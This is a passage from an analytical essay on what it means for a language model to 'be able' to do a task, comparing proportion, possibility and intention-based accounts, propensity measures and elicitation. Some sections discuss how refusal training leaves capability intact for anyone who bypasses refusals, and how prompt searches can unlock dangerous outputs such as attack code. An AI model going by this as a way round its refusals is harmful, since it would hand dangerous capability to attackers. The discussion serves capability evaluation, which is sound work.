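| Regulator | 1,000 checked attempts, even chance | 0.0007 |

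A model with a p of 0.4 can't find the flaw by the user's standard but can by the other two. All three agree about how the model behaves, so their apparent disagreement is about what follows from it. They can avoid confusion by stating p and their purpose, not just whether the model can do the task.

So context can supply a threshold, for a reason that people can state and check. However, the three thresholds run from less than 0.1 per cent to 90 per cent, which confirms Vetter's observation about the range. They also depend on matters unrelated to the model, such as the attacker's spare time. This is acceptable if the purpose determines only whether the *word* "can" applies and doesn't change the degree of the disposition, just as joining a basketball team can change whether a man counts as tall but not his height.

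### One case or a few

Vetter prefers to remove the high thresholds. If no disposition has a stimulus condition, every disposition depends on how often the manifestation occurs across all situations, and the suitable proportion can be low for all of them. In *Dispositions without Conditionals*, she develops this into the view that dispositions are a kind of possibility. Dictionary definitions support her view. The Oxford English Dictionary defines "transmissible" as "capable of being transmitted" and "fragile" partly as "easily destroyed", without using a conditional in either definition.

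On this view, disposition words differ in how much they require. For "breakable", one possible case of breaking is enough, so even the concrete block with the weak corner is breakable. Anything that has broken was breakable, just as a path that someone has walked is walkable and a disease that has been transmitted once is transmissible. Steel bridges sometimes break but aren't fragile, so "fragile" requires more. A fragile thing has to break in "a few" of the possible cases, and in more of them than things that aren't fragile.

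Vetter also considers whether "can easily break" could mean that the object breaks in at least one case close to some normal or ideal situation, which would make counting cases unnecessary. The concrete block is a counterexample, because a single unremarkable fall onto its weak corner would then make it count as fragile.

Some people use the "breakable" sense for AI capabilities and treat a single published success as proof that a model can do something. This standard is too weak for anything that chooses its tokens at random. Harding and Sharadin imagine a model called UNIFORM, which ignores its prompt and picks each token with equal probability from its vocabulary. UNIFORM could give any answer a good model could give, so it can do everything in the sense in which the block can break. If the product of 412 and 367 takes three tokens and the vocabulary has 100,000, UNIFORM begins its answer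 with 151,204 about once in 10^15 runs. Requiring success in "a few" cases, or in any proportion of cases well above zero, excludes UNIFORM.

A stricter possibility view makes every disposition, including fragility, depend on a single possible case. Its defenders define fragility as the possibility of *breaking easily*, which in many contexts means breaking under a small force. A marble block that breaks only under a sledgehammer can break, but not easily. Fragility comes in degrees because the more fragile of two things is the one that can break under the smaller force. For a language model, this would mean asking how little help it needs. A model that can multiply when simply asked would be more capable than one that needs a page of instructions, and nobody would have to weight any prompts.

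The concrete block is a problem here too. If a small force is enough to break its weak corner, there is a possible case in which the block breaks under a small force, so it counts as fragile. A defender can reply that the block doesn't break easily in this case, because the angle has to be exactly right. But saying how exact the angle must be means saying what proportion of similar falls would leave the block whole. The same problem arises with the short prompt that happens to make a weak model multiply correctly.

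Removing the stimulus condition is also awkward when the stimulus is part of the claim. Manley and Wasserman object that some dispositions plainly have two parts, such as the disposition to sneeze when near flowers. Vetter considers treating the whole phrase "sneezes when near flowers" as the manifestation, but a person who could possibly sneeze when near flowers may only be disposed to become allergic. She replies that "disposed to … when …" is largely a philosopher's phrase, so intuitions about it should carry little weight. This reply is less convincing for capabilities, because answering a question correctly involves both a question and an answer, and evaluators need to distinguish a model that can do it now from one that could learn to.

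### Success when the model "tries"

Philosophers have long analysed human abilities through motivation. Early in the twentieth century, G. E. Moore defended a simple version, on which someone is able to do whatever she would do if she chose to. Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, combines this idea with a proportion, arguing that a person has an ability if and only if she succeeds in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to perform the action. A darts player can hit the bull's eye if she hits it in enough of the possible situations in which she intends to, so the evenings when she stays at home don't count against her.

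Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from the track record, the share of actual attempts that succeeded. The track record is only evidence for the modal success rate. A benchmark score is a track record, since it measures how a model did on the questions and wordings that the testers happened to use.

Jaster deliberately defines abilities in terms of intending rather than wanting or trying. Someone may want to go dancing but want to sleep more, so the situations in which she merely wants to dance would include many that have no bearing on whether she can. Jaster also considers trying unsuitable, because many philosophers regard it as an action. An account of the ability to act would then have to explain the ability to try, and could do so only by looking at situations in which the person tries to try.

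Harding and Sharadin use "tries" for language models without assuming that models have intentions. A model tries to do a task, in their sense, when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at that task. They propose a behavioural test with two conditions:

1. If a tester changes something that matters to the task, the output changes.
2. If a tester changes something that doesn't matter, the output stays the same.

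Suppose a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?" If it is adding, its answer should change when the tester replaces 23 with 24, and should still be 57 when the tester asks for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead. If the prompt also contains an instruction to output 57 whatever the question is, replacing 23 with 24 makes no difference, so the model is repeating a number and isn't trying to add. If the prompt instead requests a random number between 50 and 60, a correct 57 is luck, and the model probably won't give it again when "+" is changed to "plus".

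A model that answers 58, changes to 59 when the 23 in the question becomes 24, and keeps its answer when the wording changes is trying to add and getting it wrong. The evaluator keeps this output and counts it as a failure. To test for the capability, the evaluator puts many questions to the model under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that aren't attempts, and looks for one set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the rest. This excludes refusals and prompts where the answer comes from copying or chance, while keeping hard but fair questions.

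The test would catch some real mistakes. Harding and Sharadin describe a study of BERT, an early language model from Google, which did well on standard questions about whether one sentence follows from others. It often relied on rules of thumb, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. When researchers wrote examples in which those rules give the wrong answer, its performance fell. BERT had been applying the rules instead of judging what follows, and on the standard questions both methods gave the same answers.

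If applied strictly, however, the test discards failures that PROP was meant to count. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in every wording and 10 wrong with the same answer in every wording. On each of the other 30, its answer changes with the wording and is right in half the wordings. Its average success rate is 75 per cent. The test requires that irrelevant changes make no difference, so the answers to those 30 questions don't count as attempts. The evaluator removes them and gets 60 out of 70, or 86 per cent, which no longer reflects the model's sensitivity to wording. Harding and Sharadin offer the test as only one way to detect attempts. They also admit that for a task such as translation any change to the input may matter, and that some cases may require researchers to look inside the model.

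### What a model can do and what it tends to do

The main objection to PROP as an account of capabilities is that a proportion over ordinary prompts measures what a model tends to do, which can differ from what it can do. Suppose that 1,000 ordinary prompts ask a model for something harmful. It refuses 980 times, makes 20 attempts and succeeds in 18 of them. Its success rate is 1.8 per cent, which combines two quantities:

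success rate = (share of prompts on which it tries) × (success rate when it tries) = 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018

A model that attempts all 1,000 and succeeds in 18 has the same success rate, but it usually fails when it tries. Someone who bypasses the first model's refusals will have a dangerous tool, while the second has no refusals to bypass. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain how different techniques work. In their view, worked examples in a prompt help a model to try the right task, whereas asking it to write out its reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. They suggest that training a model to refuse mostly makes it try less often and leaves its underlying capability intact.

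Dividing successes by attempts gives an imprecise estimate when there are few attempts. With only 20, the true rate could easily lie anywhere between about 70 and 97 per cent. The result can also mislead if the model attempts only easy questions. If it answers only the 50 easiest questions out of 1,000 and gets 49 right, its success rate on attempts is 98 per cent, although it might fail most of the rest. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions.

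*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measures propensities, or systematic tendencies to behave in particular ways, separately from capabilities. One example is a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but favours one gender or age group. It could produce the best assignments if those factors were absent, so its failures come from a tendency rather than a lack of skill.

More capability always helps with a task, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. Offered $10 for certain, a 50 per cent chance of $30 or a 1 per cent chance of $500, a model maximises its expected winnings by choosing the $30 option, which is worth $15 on average against $10 and $5. A reckless model chooses the $500 and an overcautious one the $10. The researchers therefore give each question an ideal band for the tendency θ, from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and assume:

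probability of success = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

The number a controls how sharply the probability of success falls off at the edges of the band. A makes this probability 1 in the middle, and it is about one half at either edge. If the upper limit is infinite, more of the tendency never makes success less likely, and the formula becomes a standard one for capabilities.

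The team tested 12 models on four tendencies, including risk aversion and answering beyond one's knowledge, with about 250 deliberately easy questions for each. They gave every model system prompts that pushed the tendency in one direction or the other, at seven levels of strength. For most combinations of model and tendency, the measured value followed the prompt closely, with a correlation of at least 0.9. The prompts had less effect on a few models, such as Nemo, whose measured introversion hardly changed (0.12). The measured strength of a tendency therefore depends heavily on which system prompts the space includes.

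They then trained a program to predict which questions a model would get right from ratings of what each question demands. When they tested it on 12 other models, adding ratings for tendencies to those for capabilities improved the predictions for ten of them on benchmarks the program had not seen. The average gain was small, 0.019 on AUROC, a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On benchmarks included in the training, the gain was 0.0015, too small to distinguish from zero. This is modest evidence that tendencies explain some failures that capabilities don't, but it doesn't show that proportions are useless for measuring either, since the researchers infer both from patterns of right and wrong answers.

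### Searching for the best prompt

Elicitation is the search for prompts or other aids that bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities rely on it because reliable success with one prompt is stronger evidence than failure with many. A model that reliably writes working attack code with one prompt can write attack code, even if it fails with every other prompt. Failure with 50 prompts does not show that it lacks the ability, because another prompt may work, and attackers can keep looking long after the evaluators have finished. A model's average score over ordinary prompts could therefore be low even though it can write attack code.

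Harding and Sharadin recommend searching for each model's best conditions even in ordinary comparisons, since the same prompt may hold back one model more than another. The HELM toolkit instead uses the same prompts for all models, because its makers regard prompts as part of the user's behaviour. Harding and Sharadin's approach is better for finding out what models can do, while HELM's suits a buyer whose customers won't search for special prompts. A small amount of further training can also replace some of the search. If a model performs a task after very little extra training, that is indirect evidence that it already had the capability, and the amount of training needed may indicate how hard the capability is to bring out.

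For some harmful capabilities, one success may be enough. Harding and Sharadin note that evaluators may be concerned if there is any situation in which a model produces hate speech. People can also copy a harmful text and pass it on. But one success is useful only if the user can recognise it. Anyone can recognise hate speech. If a model writes one correct recipe for a poison among 1,000 wrong ones, however, and testing each takes a week in a laboratory, the correct one is almost useless. The regulator's low threshold for finding a security flaw was reasonable only because the attacker could check every attempt.

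A single good result may also be due to luck. Suppose a model guesses on ten questions with four options each. With any one template, its chance of getting at least seven right is about 0.35 per cent. If a tester tries 200 templates and the guesses are independent, the chance that at least one template yields seven or more right answers is about 50 per cent. The more templates the tester tries, the higher the best score is likely to be, even if the model has no ability. Testing the chosen template on ten new questions corrects for this, because a guessing model's chance of getting at least seven right is again about 0.35 per cent.

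Hints are a harder problem because a long search tends to produce prompts that contain part of the solution. A tester can detect a crude hint by changing the question and checking whether the answer changes too. A chemist who describes nine of the ten steps in a synthesis and gets the last one from the model has shown less than a novice who gets all ten from it. The chemist's result shows what a chemist can do with the model, and Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what users can do with a model from claims about the model itself. A regulator needs both kinds of claim, because the danger depends on how many people know enough to write a prompt like the chemist's.

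### Average, best and worst

Evaluators can report the average over many prompts, the best result or the worst. These measure different things and may rank models differently. Model A, for instance, scores higher than model B when each is judged by its best group of prompts, but lower when each is judged by its equal-weight average or its worst group.

The average result across prompts describes what happens to people who ask in varied ways, while the best result describes what someone can achieve by searching for a good prompt. The worst result matters when users can't rephrase or check, as with a model that reads emergency calls. For harmful behaviour, the prompt that gets the best performance from the model is also the one that causes the most harm to other people.

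The best and worst results also depend on how many templates the evaluator tried. The table shows the results to expect, in per cent, from trying different numbers of templates on a hypothetical model whose scores across templates follow a bell curve with an average of 70 per cent and a standard deviation of five points.

| Templates tried | Best | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77.7 | 70 | 62.3 |
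| 100 | 82.5 | 70 | 57.5 |
| 1,000 | 86.2 | 70 | 53.8 |

Trying more templates makes the average more precise but widens the gap between the best and worst results. A best score therefore means little unless we know how many prompts were tried, and two companies' best scores are comparable only if they searched equally hard for good prompts. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest using the 95th and 5th percentiles, which are steadier because they converge as the number of templates grows.

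"Worst case" can also mean the model's score with its worst template or the share of questions it answers correctly with every template. Suppose that each of ten templates makes a model fail a different tenth of the questions. Its score with the worst template is 90 per cent, but the share it answers correctly with all ten is zero, because it fails every question with one of them. Thakur and colleagues used the second measure, which helps to explain why the number of school problems Phi-4 solved in every wording was far lower than the number it solved in the original wording. A company that will choose one fixed template needs the first measure, and someone who wants to know whether a particular answer would survive rephrasing needs the second.

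### Elicited performance as a proportion

A defender of PROP can reply that the best result is also a proportion. When a tester finds the best template and reports that the model solves 90 per cent of questions with it, the figure is the share of cases using that template in which the model succeeds. Elicitation has narrowed the prompt space, just as mentioning a building site narrows the range of falls that matter to a construction worker.

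The reply is right about the figure but leaves out the search. In symbols, with S(b) as the share of questions that a model solves with prompting method b:

elicited score = the largest value of S(b) among the methods tried

S(b) is a proportion, but taking its largest value counts only the most successful method, which the tester can identify only from the results. If testers could narrow the space without limit, they could reduce it to one successful run, and every model would have a success rate of 100 per cent in some space. A space containing only the concrete block's fall onto its weak corner is this narrow.

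A proportional analysis can count whole searches as cases instead of single prompts. In each search, a person with a certain level of skill spends a certain amount of time trying to get the model to do the task. If three prompts in 1,000 work and the person tries 500 at random, the search succeeds with probability 1 − 0.997^500, or 78 per cent. The proportion for the same model rises from 0.3 per cent of prompts to 78 per cent of searches because the stimulus condition has changed from "when someone asks" to "when someone tries 500 prompts". A regulator can fix the skill and the time before seeing any results, and can use the same searches for every model.

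Searches take a lot of resources, so the sample will be small. If ten independent searches all fail, the 95 per cent upper limit on the proportion that would succeed is 26 per cent, which is far too high to be reassuring about a dangerous capability. Also, once one searcher publishes a working prompt, later users don't need to search, and the proportion measured beforehand is out of date.
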